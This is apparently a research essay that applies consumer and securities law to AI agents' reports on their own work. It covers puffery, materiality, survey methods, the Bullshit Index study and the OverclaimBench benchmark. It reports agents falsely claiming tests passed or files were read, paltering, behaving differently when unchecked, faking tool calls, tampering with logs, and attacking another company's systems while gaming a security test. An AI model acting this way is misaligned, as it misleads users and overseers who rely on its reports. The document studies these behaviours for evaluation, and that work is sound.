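Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average probabilities for statements the model claimed were true and false, respectively, σ is the standard deviation of *p*, and *q* is the share of statements claimed as true. Suppose a model gives half its statements a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. If it asserts the likely ones and denies the rest, *r* is 1 and the index is 0. If it does the reverse, *r* is −1 and the index is again 0, because a consistent liar's claims depend on its beliefs as closely as an honest speaker's do. If it asserts half of each group and denies the other half, *r* is 0 and the index is 1.

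Liang and colleagues tested this in a simulated shop, using two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after preference training for immediate user satisfaction. A shopper asks about a feature, and the assistant has private information that says the cheapest product has it, says the product lacks it, or doesn't mention it. For Llama-3-8b, training raised the rate of positive claims from 20.9% to 84.5% when the information was missing, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when the product lacked the feature. The Bullshit Index rose from 0.379 to 0.665. The models' internal probabilities had not worsened to the same degree, so training seems to have weakened the link between what the models represented internally and what they claimed.

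A judge model also sorted the responses into four categories: empty rhetoric (flowery language with no substance), paltering (true statements used to create a false impression), weasel words (vague qualifiers that avoid commitment) and unverified claims (confident assertions without evidence). In the shop, training increased paltering by 57.8%, unverified claims by 55.6%, empty rhetoric by 39.8% and weasel words by 26.8%, while more users gave top ratings. The increases were under 10% on a broader set of 2,400 scenarios. Among larger commercial and open models, asking for step-by-step reasoning increased empty rhetoric and paltering, and all four increased when the user's interests conflicted with a company's.

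These results show how one kind of training affected small models that are now old, so they don't give a rate for current systems. The categories are also hard to apply consistently. Human raters agreed on them little better than chance (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.03 to 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement), although the judge model matched the majority view 70% to 90% of the time.

### Bullshit and puffery

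Only one of the four categories closely resembles puffery. Liang and colleagues estimated how each category affected the value of shoppers' purchases, holding the other three constant. The table lists their estimates alongside the closest concepts in advertising law and invented examples from a code review. Negative numbers mean worse purchases.

| Category | In a code review | Nearest legal idea | Before training | After training |
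|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | "A truly deep dive into your codebase" | Puffery | 0.11 (not significant) | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Weasel words | "Experts would generally approve of this design" | Implied claim that support exists | −0.15 | 0.04 (not significant) |
| Paltering | "I checked 24 files line by line", with 16 unread | Misleading omission | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claim | "All tests pass", with no test run | Claim without a reasonable basis | −0.58 | −0.53 |

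The top row shows that empty praise did shoppers no measurable harm. This is some of the evidence that Tushnet and Hoffman complain is missing for the courts' lenient treatment of puffery. But the estimate treats each category's effect as separate and adds them up, so it cannot detect a boast that does harm only in combination with the sentence beside it, as Papa John's slogan did when it followed the claims about tomatoes and dough.

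Paltering did the most harm after training, and both a fact-check and MASK would tend to miss it. To catch it, an evaluator has to consider what the reader comes to believe.

### The cost of leaving intent out

Consumer law ignores motive because the buyer loses the same money whether or not the seller meant to mislead, and this reasoning applies well to language models. If an agent falsely reports that software passed its tests and a developer releases it, the developer has the same bugs to fix whether the agent lost track or made the result up. Requiring proof of intent, as fraud law requires proof of knowledge or recklessness, would also favour opaque systems, because a company could make its model harder to fault by hiding the model's reasoning.

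Jones and Bergen point out that a definition covering every false or misleading output groups random errors with falsehoods that respond to incentives, and the latter probably carry greater risks. The earlier example, "I read all 40 files", can be false for different reasons, which need different fixes. One agent writes it because the harness dropped part of the session, and giving the model a list of the files it opened may be enough to fix that. Another writes it because training rewarded confident summaries regardless of what happened, so the reward has to change. A third writes it only when nothing in its surroundings suggests a check. Penalising the false reports that evaluators catch could teach this agent to recognise checks more accurately, so it needs independent monitoring and tests it cannot easily identify.

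All three agents rightly fail a test that ignores intent, because they mislead their readers equally. Knowing the intent helps later, when the developer chooses how to fix the model. The Bullshit Index can help distinguish mistaken beliefs from indifference to the truth when there is a belief to measure, and varying the chance that a statement will be checked can show whether the model responds to incentives. Rerunning a set of tasks with different chances of a check takes far less work than retraining a model to correct the wrong fault.

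## What a reasonable listener takes the statement to mean

Two people can draw different conclusions from the same closing message, so an evaluator has to decide whose reading counts before asking whether the message misled anyone. Advertising law starts with the people the seller is addressing. When a seller aims a claim at a specific group, such as children, the elderly or the terminally ill, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. The EU directive has a similar rule for people who are especially vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, provided the trader could have foreseen the effect.

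The same approach can also excuse a speaker. In a case about land sales, the FTC considered how sophisticated the buyers were. A phrase that would confuse the public may be clear in a document that only engineers read.

Listeners also interpret a statement using the rest of the message and the situation, which for an agent's report includes the original request. If a developer asks for a review of 40 files and the agent reports "Review complete," the developer will assume it reviewed all 40. The FTC treats omissions in much the same way, judging a seller's silence by what the typical buyer would expect.

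### Novices, experts and software

A novice who can't read code takes "All tests pass" to mean only that somebody checked the software and it passed. An experienced developer takes it to mean that the agent ran the whole test suite on the final version of the code and no test failed. She also knows that a test suite can be too small to prove much, and she has probably learned to ignore words like "thorough". Her expertise protects her against vague praise, but a specific false claim may give her more false beliefs than it gives the novice.

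An agent seldom knows who will read its report. A developer may forward it to a manager, who forwards it to a customer. Under FTC rules, if a claim has two reasonable meanings, the seller is liable if either is false. This suggests that, by default, an agent's report should be true as each foreseeable reader would understand it. The trade association ACT has urged the FTC to recognise that reasonable expectations of an AI system vary with its purpose, audience, use and disclosures. That argues against assuming the same reader for every product.

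Some reports go to software. For example, a script may search the agent's closing message for "All tests pass" and then release the product. The script has no beliefs, so the evaluator has to consider what the people who set it up expected. Presumably, they expected the agent to write that phrase only after running the tests. A false report does more damage here than it would with a human reader, who could become suspicious.

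Another language model may read the report, for instance when one agent divides a job among several others. Confident closing messages can mislead models too, including judge models. An evaluator can test for this by giving the receiving model two versions of the report and counting how often it reruns the tests after each, without having to settle what the model believes.

### Surveys with a control group

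Judges often decide what an advertisement conveys by imagining its audience. In *On Puffery*, Tushnet discusses a 2007 case about internet advertisements in which the satellite company DirecTV contrasted its sharp picture with an unwatchable one. The trial court thought people might rely on the advertisements because high-definition television was new and buyers were confused about it. The appeals court disagreed, finding it hard to imagine that anyone could be fooled into thinking cable looked that bad. Tushnet argues that the appeals court failed to imagine a customer who might know how cable looked on her old set but have no idea how it would look on a new high-definition one.

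A survey can measure what people take a statement to mean, so that no one has to guess. Sayyed lists the copy test as one kind of outside evidence that the FTC can use for an implied claim. In a copy test, researchers show people the advertisement and ask what they took it to mean.

In the usual design, researchers recruit people from the target audience and randomly assign them to two groups. The test group sees the real message, and the control group sees a version that lacks only the disputed wording. Everyone then answers the same questions. It helps to start with an open question, such as "What did this message tell you about the review?", because a question that mentions unread files may give people the idea. Some people in the control group will report the disputed belief anyway, because they guessed, misread the message or already assumed it. Researchers subtract their share from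 the test group's share to find how much of the belief the wording caused.

Suppose an evaluator tests what the word "thorough" conveys by showing 200 developers the message "I did a thorough review. This is ready to ship", and 60% of them believe that the agent read every file. A control group of another 200 reads the same message without "thorough", and 20% believe it. Subtracting the control group's share gives a net figure of 60% − 20% = 40%. Tushnet writes that almost any court would grant relief if an advertisement deceived 25% of consumers, net of control, and 40% is well above that level.

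The size of the groups matters. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 200) ≈ 0.045,

which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 31% to 49%. With only 50 readers in each group, the interval would widen to roughly 22% to 58%, and the evaluator could no longer be confident that the true figure exceeds 25%.

Tushnet offers 25% as a level that would satisfy nearly every court, not as a minimum, so an evaluator can set a lower threshold where a mistake would do serious harm.

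Choosing a control is harder for omissions. Suppose the message is "Review complete", and 70% of readers wrongly believe that the agent read every file. In a control group that reads "Done", 65% might believe the same, because the belief came from the request rather than from either wording. The net figure would be only 5%, so an evaluator using this control would pass a message that left most of its readers misinformed. A better control would be the original message plus "I did not open 16 of the 40 files." If only 10% of its readers still believe that the agent read everything, leaving out that sentence accounts for a net 60%.

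### What people hear in a vague word

Surveys are especially useful for words that courts consider too vague to be false. One court excused the slogan "America's Favorite Pasta" partly because "favorite" could mean the pasta people buy most or the one they like best. Tushnet replies that researchers can find out which meanings people have in mind and how many share each one.

The FTC did this for products described as "green" or "eco-friendly". Substantial numbers of consumers took the words to mean something quite specific:

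| Meaning | Share of consumers |
|---|---|
| Made from recycled materials | 61% |
| Recyclable | 59% |
| Made with renewable materials | 54% |
| Biodegradable | 53% |
| Made with renewable energy | 48% |
| Non-toxic | 45% |
| Compostable | 40% |
| No negative environmental impact | 27% |

The agency concluded that marketers should not make such claims without qualification, since hardly any could substantiate every reasonable interpretation. The word "thorough" in an agent's report on code may well have several reasonable interpretations too. One developer might take it to mean that the agent opened every file, another that it ran the tests, and a third that it looked for security flaws. If enough developers take it in each of these ways, an agent that has done only one of the three should say which.

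### Whether people believe puffery

Researchers have studied belief in puffery since at least 1980, when Rotfeld and Rotzoll's *Is Advertising Puffery Believed?* reported that a substantial share of consumers believed puffs, contrary to what the courts assume.

Some evidence appears to support the courts. *Research: Most beauty ad claims don't hold up* (University of Nebraska-Lincoln, 2015) describes a study of nearly 300 beauty advertisements from seven magazines. A panel chosen to represent the average consumer sorted each claim as an outright lie, an omission, vague or acceptable, and found only 18% of the claims acceptable. However, the panel's form listed "outright lie" as an option, which prompted them to look for lies in a way that someone leafing through a magazine does not. Shoppers can also buy a cream even if they would call its promise of youthful skin vague when asked.

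Xu and Wyer studied a different kind of puffery in *Consumers have mixed reactions to puffery in advertising* (2010). They used the term for details that are presented as important but are inconsequential and often meaningless, and found that such details do not always win consumers over. A coding agent might produce something similar by writing that it had "hardened the reconciliation layer against state drift" after renaming two variables. The legal exemption for puffery wouldn't obviously cover this, because the sentence reads as a report of a technical fact. A novice can't tell whether it describes a week's work or none.

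These results don't justify assuming that everyone ignores boasts or that everyone believes them. They come from advertising, where people are more wary than when they read an account of work they delegated, so readers of a self-report are probably less sceptical than these results suggest.

### How people read expressions of confidence

People disagree widely about what ordinary words for uncertainty mean. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which people took "possible" to mean anything from a 17% to an 89% chance, with an average of 42%. People also took "possible" to mean a higher chance when a speaker was talking about deafness than about insomnia, even though the two conditions were equally common. Similarly, "there may be a security flaw" could sound more probable to a reader than "there may be a spelling mistake".

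Expressing uncertainty in numbers is of limited help. Listeners tend to prefer numbers, while speakers tend to prefer words. But people treat multiples of five as round numbers, so they hear "65%" as an approximation and "52%" as a calculated figure. Ulmer and colleagues warn that numbers from a machine can imply precision that the machine doesn't have.

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested whether people act on these expressions. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers of English and French, 45 of English and German, and 45 of English and Japanese. Participants saw difficult geography questions, such as the capital of Kiribati, with the opening words of an AI system's reply, such as "I think it's...", but not the answer. They then chose whether to rely on the system or look the answer up. They did this 30 times in each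 language, with openings that ranged from weak to strong certainty, plus a few plain ones such as "The answer is...".

When the opening expressed strong certainty, participants relied on it 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. Rathi and colleagues then multiplied these rates by how often each model was wrong when it used strong wording, to estimate the chance that a person would rely on a confidently worded wrong answer. For GPT-4o, the most accurate of the three models, the estimate was 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. These estimates are rough because the error rates came from exam questions and the reliance rates from geography trivia, and all three models date from 2024. The reliance rates should stay accurate for longer than the error rates, because they describe how people respond to words.

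The most important finding for self-reports may be that people relied on answers with no expression of certainty even more than on answers that expressed strong certainty. Shortening "I'm absolutely certain that all tests pass" to "All tests pass" would therefore make the message sound more modest without making readers any more careful. An evaluator who looks only for boastful language would miss the plain statements that people rely on most.

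Translation can't fix the differences between languages. The models hedged more in Japanese than in English, as Japanese speakers do, but the same bilingual participants were also more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese. A hedge doesn't work well as a warning in a language where hedging is ordinary politeness.

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, showed native speakers of seven languages 80 answers each, worded with varying certainty, and asked how confident the AI model seemed to be that each answer was right. Readers gave a lower and an upper bound. In English these averaged 39% and 61%, so the wording left a typical reader with a range of more than 20 percentage points. Italian and Hindi speakers saw more confidence in the least certain expressions than most of the others did, while Japanese speakers saw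 less in the most certain ones.

This last finding can be reconciled with the geography experiment, in which Japanese wording produced the most reliance. Readers in the geography experiment decided whether to trust the model, while these readers judged how sure it was. A reader can think a model sounds only fairly sure and still rely on it. The samples are small, with seven to ten readers per language after exclusions. Terranova and colleagues also excluded readers who gave very low ratings to high-certainty expressions or very high ratings to low-certainty ones, which may have removed some real differences in interpretation.

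The length of an answer also affects readers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers when they saw the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The overestimate shrank when the researchers reworded the explanations to match the models' internal confidence. Those experiments concerned factual questions, but a long closing message with headings and a list of changes could plausibly have the same effect on someone who wants to know whether the work is finished.

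### Whether general disclaimers change the reading

Most chatbots display a permanent warning, such as ChatGPT's "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." If users take this warning seriously, a reasonable listener already discounts everything the model writes, and few of its statements about itself could mislead anyone.

In *Algorithmic UDAP* (short for "unfair or deceptive acts or practices"), Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (2025) doubt that such warnings have this effect. They argue that people may still reasonably rely on an answer when it looks highly plausible or comes from a service they expect to be authoritative, such as a tax or healthcare assistant. Courts have been sceptical of disclaimers in other settings. When the FTC sued FleetCor over advertised fuel savings, the company pointed to the disclaimers in its advertisements, and the judge replied that their "tiny, inscrutable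 print" did not correct the overall impression. Even a visible qualification can fail. Tushnet notes that people who read "green: made with recycled materials" still infer environmental benefits that the seller did not mention.

A Georgia court took a more favourable view of disclaimers in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it produced a false summary in which the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost without a trial. One of the court's reasons was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. OpenAI warned its users about errors, and ChatGPT had replied to Riehl that it could not open his link. Riehl also had access to the real complaint, soon established that the accusation was false and never published it. The court's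 other reasons included Walters's failure to show that OpenAI was at fault.

The case is a poor guide to self-reports because it concerned a statement about a third person, made to a journalist who could compare it with a document he already had. A developer who asks whether the tests passed usually can't check the answer without opening the log or running the tests herself. Riehl also received a specific warning about the link, which described what the model had been unable to do, when he needed to know. A notice under every conversation can't provide that information, because its wording is the same whether the model read 40 files or none.

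"Can make mistakes" also suggests errors in the work rather than false reports about what was done. A developer can accept that an agent's code might contain bugs and still believe the agent when it reports that it ran the tests, just as a client who knows that accountants make errors doesn't expect hers to invent a meeting with the tax office. The FTC has cited a figure that, more than 90% of the time, consumers accept AI outputs without checking them. Since the warnings are common, this suggests that they don't make most people check, though it doesn't show how people would behave without them. A survey could isolate the disclaimer's effect by showing two groups the same closing message, one with the disclaimer and one without, and asking both what the agent did.

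### The FTC's proposal on what users expect

In July 2026 the FTC proposed its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), following an executive order from President Trump the previous December. The proposal is based on the premise that AI companies have told the public, directly or by implication, that their systems try to give the best answer that technology and budgets allow. The agency believes consumers reasonably expect AI systems to aim for "truthful and accurate outputs", as quoted in the law firm Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*. A company that steers its system toward other objectives without adequate disclosure would therefore be likely to deceive them.

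In a passage quoted in IAPP's *A view from DC*, the FTC accepts that users may expect a chatbot to balance accuracy with brevity, clarity and relevance, and that someone might ask for deliberately inaccurate output as entertainment. The FTC also allows companies to change users' expectations through disclosure, but not through a clause in the terms of service. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the more a disclosure conflicts with what consumers reasonably expect, the more prominent and persistent it has to be.

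Sayyed's main objection is still the lack of surveys, since the FTC derives one promise for a whole industry from the marketing of several companies. He argues that the 90% figure may show that people rely on AI outputs, but it doesn't show what they think the developers were aiming for. People might rely just as heavily on a system they expect to balance accuracy against safety, legality and tone. He also considers the proposal one-sided, because the FTC includes the pursuit of "equity" among its examples of deceptive steering but exempts undisclosed refusals on cybersecurity grounds without asking whether users expect them. In Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, Fentonmiller (2026) complains more bluntly that the agency does not identify one false advertisement or one deceived consumer.

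In their joint *Comments*, the advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They argue that a language model has no neutral version that steering could distort, because developers can't produce anything useful without making choices about its behaviour. They compare the proposal to a rule that a newspaper with an undisclosed slant must change its editorial practices or print a government-approved warning, which they believe would violate the First Amendment.

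The five-page proposal has met some resistance, and it would not bind the courts even if the FTC adopted it. The commissioners voted 2–0 to publish it, and the comment period closed on July 31. At the end of August, the Federal Register still listed it as a proposed statement.

The critics' arguments are much weaker against a claim such as "I read all 40 files". The three groups deny that accuracy is a coherent standard for a model's behaviour as a whole, but they accept that individual facts in its output can be accurate or inaccurate. Sayyed, too, would let the FTC act on verifiable representations. However, the proposal may not cover such claims, because the FTC distinguishes deliberate steering from errors caused by technical limitations. A false report from an agent that lost track of which files it had opened would count as an error. An agent that learned to write confident reports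 because its developer rewarded them is harder to classify, since the developer chose the reward but presumably did not want the false reports.

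## When a false statement changes a decision

Some false beliefs don't change what a person does. If an agent says it opened the files in alphabetical order when it actually started with the newest, the developer will do what she would have done anyway, so the false claim is not material. American consumer law and securities law define materiality differently, and the difference affects how an evaluator should treat a model's self-reports.

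### Consumers and shareholders

The FTC considers a claim material if it is likely to affect what a consumer does, including things other than buying. The agency once brought a complaint against Volkswagen over inaccurate instructions for installing an oil filter, which mattered to people who already had the car. Consumers don't need good reasons for caring about a claim, because the agency takes their preferences as given. It presumes that express claims are material, though a company can rebut that presumption. Where no presumption applies, the agency may look for a survey, credible testimony or a higher price for products with the advertised feature. The American Bar Association's *Deceptive and Unfair Practices* describes this account of materiality, from 1983, as the starting point for the agency's later decisions. Reed Smith notes that the July 2026 proposal on AI systems keeps the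 materiality requirement.

The securities test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). A company called National had bought 34% of TSC and then proposed to buy all of TSC's assets. The two companies recommended the deal to TSC's shareholders in a statement that did not mention that National's president chaired TSC's board. A lower court ruled for a shareholder who complained, defining a material fact as one that a reasonable shareholder *might* consider important.

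The justices thought this standard was too low. Managers afraid of being sued would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information", which would not help them decide how to vote. The justices required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important because it significantly altered the "total mix" of information available. The statement had prominently disclosed National's 34% stake and its five nominees among TSC's ten directors. Because shareholders already had that information, the chairman's other job was not so obviously important that a judge could rule on it without a trial.

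The FTC's test concerns what consumers do, and the agency treats materiality and injury as "different names for the same concept", since consumers are harmed when they would otherwise have chosen differently. Under the securities test, which concerns how shareholders deliberate, a fact can be material even if learning it would not have changed a shareholder's vote. The securities test also lacks the FTC's presumption that express claims are material.

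The FTC's presumption suits false express claims such as "All tests pass", but the securities test is more useful for omissions because it depends on what else the reader knew. If the agent reports that it opened 24 of 40 files, it doesn't also need to say that the review is incomplete.

### The cost of checking

Often the decision that a self-report affects is whether to check the work. Let *p* be the user's estimate of the chance that the work is right, *L* the loss if it is wrong, and *c* the cost of checking. If she does not check, her expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *L*. If she checks, she pays *c* and, assuming that checking always prevents the loss, nothing more. She should therefore check when

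(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*.

Equivalently, she checks when *p* is below 1 − *c*/*L*. A statement changes her decision only if it moves her estimate across that line.

Suppose a faulty release would cost a developer $1,000 and checking the work would cost $50. She skips the check if she is more than 95% sure the work is right. The table gives invented figures for how three messages might affect her.

| What the agent writes | *p* | Expected loss without checking | What she does |
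|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about quality | 0.80 | $200 | Checks |
| "A robust solution" | 0.82 | $180 | Checks |
| "All tests pass" | 0.97 | $30 | Releases without checking |

If the agent writes "All tests pass" whether or not it is true, the sentence gives her no information about the work, which still has a 0.80 chance of being right. The claim leads her to skip a $50 check and face an expected loss of $200, so it costs her $150 on average. "A robust solution" makes her slightly more confident, but she still checks, so the phrase causes her no extra loss.

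The jump to 0.97 depends on what she believes about the agent. Suppose she thinks it always writes "All tests pass" when the work is right, and writes it 12.4% of the time when the work is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the work is right, given the message, is

0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.124) ≈ 0.97.

For an agent that always writes the sentence, the 12.4% becomes 100% and the answer falls back to 0.80.

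The two legal tests can give different results for a claim that raises her estimate to 0.94. Her expected loss without checking would be $60, so she would still check. The claim has not changed her decision, but it has strongly influenced her thinking, which is enough for the securities test. It could also satisfy the FTC's test, which concerns the likely effect on consumers generally. For example, a developer who would have to pay $100 for the same check would skip it at 0.94.

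Securities law has a test close to the left side of the inequality. The Supreme Court adopted it in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), a case about merger negotiations. When an event may never happen, its materiality depends on balancing its probability against its anticipated magnitude, according to a passage reproduced by Open Textbooks. NYU Law's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson, 485 U.S. 224 (1988)* points out that this leaves the threshold open, since nobody has said whether the product of the two must reach $1 million or $10 million. When the decision is whether to check a statement, the threshold is the cost of checking.

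The assumption that checking prevents the loss is optimistic. If a check finds only half of all faults, it is worth $100 to the developer at *p* = 0.80, so she would still pay $50 for it. A false claim that stops her from checking then costs her $50 instead of $150. If a check finds fewer than a quarter of the faults, it is worth less than $50, so she wouldn't pay for it anyway and the false claim costs her nothing. False claims therefore do the most damage to users whose checks work well.

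### Small overstatements added together

By this rule, "A robust solution" is harmless to the developer in the example, but millions of people may read similar phrases, and some of them will be close to their own threshold. Suppose the check costs $190 instead of $50. At an estimate of 0.80, a user expects to lose $200 by not checking, so she checks. If the phrase raises her estimate to 0.82, she thinks the expected loss is only $180 and skips the check, which costs her $10 on average. If this happens to one user in a hundred, a million users lose $100,000 in total. The FTC made a similar allowance in its 1980 letter on unfair practices. It dismissed trivial harms but said that an injury may be substantial if it does "a small harm to a large number of people".

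Small overstatements can also accumulate within one message. If each of eight flattering phrases raised the developer's estimate by 0.02, together they would raise it from 0.80 to 0.96, and she would stop checking. Readers probably discount the later phrases, but an evaluator who judged each phrase separately would miss the combined effect.

Accountants face the same problem. In *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American securities regulator, give their views on errors in financial statements. They consider a company whose errors together overstate its net income by 4%. Its managers and auditor treat this as immaterial because no single item is off by more than 5%. The staff accept the 5% threshold only as a starting point for analysis. They want auditors to consider each error separately and then all of them together. A material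 overstatement of revenue misleads investors even if an equal overstatement of expenses leaves profit unchanged.

A small error can also be material because of what it hides. The staff's examples include errors that turn a loss into a profit, help managers qualify for a bonus or conceal an unlawful transaction. An agent that writes "All 500 tests pass" when 499 did has overstated the result by only 0.2%, but if company policy forbids a release with any failing test, the one failure is enough to block the release. Proskauer's *Supreme Court Rejects Bright Lines Materiality Test* describes a 2011 case in which the Court rejected a drug manufacturer's argument that materiality should depend on whether reports revealed a statistically significant increase in harmful side effects.

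### Stakes the model cannot see

An agent usually doesn't know what a failure would cost the user or how easily she could check. Suppose a check costs $50 and the estimates are the same as before. Without any claim, the developer would check if the possible loss exceeded $250. After reading "All tests pass", she would check only if it exceeded about $1,667. The false claim therefore changes her decision when the possible loss is between those amounts, and the expected harm rises from zero at $250 to about $283 at $1,667. Users with the most at stake may thus be better protected than those with a moderate amount at stake, provided they know what is at stake and can afford to check.

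Many users can't afford to check a model's claims about its code. A small-business owner who would have to pay a consultant $500 to examine the code won't spend that to avoid an expected loss of $200. The claim "All tests pass" doesn't affect whether she checks, but it may affect whether she uses the software. If using it would earn her $100, she should use it when the probability that it works, *p*, is 0.97, but not when *p* is 0.80. If the claim is false and persuades her to use the software when *p* is really 0.80, she loses $100 on average, the $200 expected loss minus the $100 she earns. An evaluator who considered only checking would miss this loss. In its 1980 letter, the FTC recognised the same difficulty for shoppers, who could in theory avoid many injuries by hiring experts to test every product but could seldom afford to.

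The FTC's 1983 letter cites a definition from a standard restatement of tort law, under which a fact is also material if the speaker knows that the particular listener is likely to consider it important. For example, if a user mentions that a clinic will start using the software tonight, the fact that a feature is untested may be material, even if the feature is minor.

When the stakes are unknown, someone still has to bear the risk of a wrong guess. The U.S. Supreme Court resolved doubts about materiality in favour of shareholders, partly because management controls what goes into the statement. The same reasoning applies to an agent, which can easily add the sentence "I did not run the tests", while leaving it out can cause the user far more trouble than writing it would take.

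### When users stop believing the claim

The false claim does $150 of harm only while the developer believes it. Once she learns that the agent writes "All tests pass" every time, she ignores the sentence and goes back to paying $50 for each check, so the next false claim doesn't affect her decision and, by that measure, does no harm.

Not being able to trust the report still costs her about $16 per task. With the more reliable agent she had imagined, the message would appear on about 82% of tasks, and she would check only the rest. Her average cost would be about $34 per task, including the occasional undetected fault. Without a report she can trust, she pays $50 every time. She will probably also distrust accurate reports from other agents if she can't tell which ones are accurate.

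No single statement causes this loss, so an evaluator has to look for it in the agent's general practice. The SEC's staff take this approach to companies that adjust their earnings by amounts too small to matter individually. They presume that investors would consider the practice itself significant, because it gives management control over a margin of error in every earnings figure.

### False claims that turn out to be harmless

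In the example, the work is right 80% of the time even when the agent has run no tests. In those cases the developer comes out $50 ahead, because she skipped a check that would have found nothing. In the other 20% she loses $950 more than she would have by checking. On average she still loses $150 (0.2 × $950 − 0.8 × $50), but an evaluator who counted only failed releases would record four out of five false claims as harmless.

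Courts avoid this by judging materiality as of the time of the statement. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Securities Misrepresentations or Omissions Materiality*, tells jurors to consider the circumstances as they existed then. This is hard once jurors know the outcome, and NYU Law warns that hindsight may distort their estimates of how likely an event had seemed. An evaluator can reduce the problem by rating a claim's importance before finding out whether the software worked.

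A shaving-cream case shows why a claim about testing matters even when the product works. Television commercials for Colgate-Palmolive's Rapid Shave appeared to show the cream softening sandpaper so well that a razor shaved it clean at once. The "sandpaper" was plexiglass covered in sand, and real sandpaper needed to soak for about 80 minutes. The company argued that buyers care only whether a product performs as shown, so the substitution could not be material.

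Chief Justice Warren (1965), in *Federal Trade Commission v. Colgate-Palmolive Co.*, rejected this argument. He assumed for the ruling that the cream could shave sandpaper and that the company had confirmed it by experiment. The commercials were still deceptive because they told viewers they were seeing the proof for themselves rather than taking the seller's word for it. He compared this to inventing a celebrity's testimonial or falsely stating that a product had been certified.

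A developer might not accept an agent's opinion that the code works, but she accepts the statement "All tests pass" because test results seem to be independent evidence.

### Severity and permission

Many people would object to this weighing of consequences because they think honesty should not depend on it. Immanuel Kant argued that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. Even someone who finds Kant's view too strict could worry about a model that is truthful only when it estimates that a false statement would do serious harm. Its estimates would often be wrong because it lacks information about what is at stake, and users could not rely on anything it said about matters it rated unimportant.

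The objection shows that materiality shouldn't decide which falsehoods a model may tell, but it is a much weaker argument against using materiality to rank them afterwards. Someone who believes that all lying is wrong can still think some lies are worse than others. For example, an evaluator can record that "I opened the files in alphabetical order" and "All tests pass" are both false, but treat the second as far more serious and fix it first.

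Accounting rules separate how serious a misstatement is from whether it is allowed. The SEC's staff say a company may not deliberately make misstatements, even ones too small to matter. American companies with publicly traded securities have a separate duty to keep books that are accurate in reasonable detail, so a deliberate error can be unlawful even if no investor would care. The staff are more forgiving of insignificant mistakes that arise in the ordinary running of a system, but they see little excuse for leaving a known error in place when correcting it would cost little. A developer that has measured how often its model invents test results also knows about the error, even if nobody can establish what the model intended.

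The FTC uses materiality to decide what is permitted, which makes sense for an agency with limited staff, but an evaluator who has already found a false statement in a transcript saves no work by leaving it out of the results.

Omissions need different treatment, because penalising every one would produce the avalanche of trivia that worried the justices. The agent may therefore leave out details that aren't material, such as the order in which it opened the files, but it must disclose that it never opened 16 of them.

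## Claims about work done

Reports of finished work are the easiest self-reports to judge, because agents tend to describe their work in specific terms and the harness has usually logged what they did. An evaluator can compare "I read all 40 files" with a log of 24 opened files without a theory of what the model believes.

The meaning of "I did a thorough review" depends on what the user asked for. If a developer writes, "Look through this folder and tell me if anything worries you," an agent that samples ten files and finds a bug has arguably done the job. If it calls that review thorough, she can dispute only the word "thorough." But if she writes, "Review every file in this folder before we ship," her request defines a complete job. She will then take "thorough" to mean that the agent reviewed every file, and she can check the log to see whether it did.

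A log can show that the text of a file reached the model, but not that the model used it. Agents may also tamper with the log, so the evaluator should keep it somewhere they can't write to. Smyth and colleagues cite a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to game a security test. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

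### Five assignments and 1,140 reviews

In September 2026 Smyth and colleagues released their file reviews as a test suite called OverclaimBench. They wrote five assignments and planted defects in the material for each one.

| Assignment | Material | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 code files | 4, including full card numbers that the service stores and returns |
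| Infrastructure review | 100 configuration files | 1, a fraud alarm with its response switched off |
| Release check on a payments service | 221 code files | 4, including a batch operation that authorises only the first account |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 proof files | 3 incorrect steps |
| Planning a software team's next work period | 519 documents | 3, including a backup job that reports success while failing |

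Before running any agents, they checked that a model given only the relevant files could find each defect, and that it no longer reported the defect once they had repaired it.

The prompt requested a one-page brief that included how the agent had scoped its review, so a brief that didn't mention unread files left out information the prompt had directly requested. Nothing in the prompts gave the agents a reason to lie. The largest assignment also fit within the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of all eight proprietary models, filling only 76% of the smallest. These eight ran in their makers' own coding tools, and four models with publicly available weights ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Every model did every assignment 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three involving code.

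The standard for having read a file was lenient. A file counted as read if the model received even one line that appeared in no other file, including in search results. One GPT-5.6 Sol run met this standard for all 240 proofs but received only 57% of their lines, and its statement that it had read them all still passed. Of the runs that met the standard for every file, 17.8% received less than half of the lines. The results therefore probably understate how often "I read every file" was false in the ordinary sense of "read".

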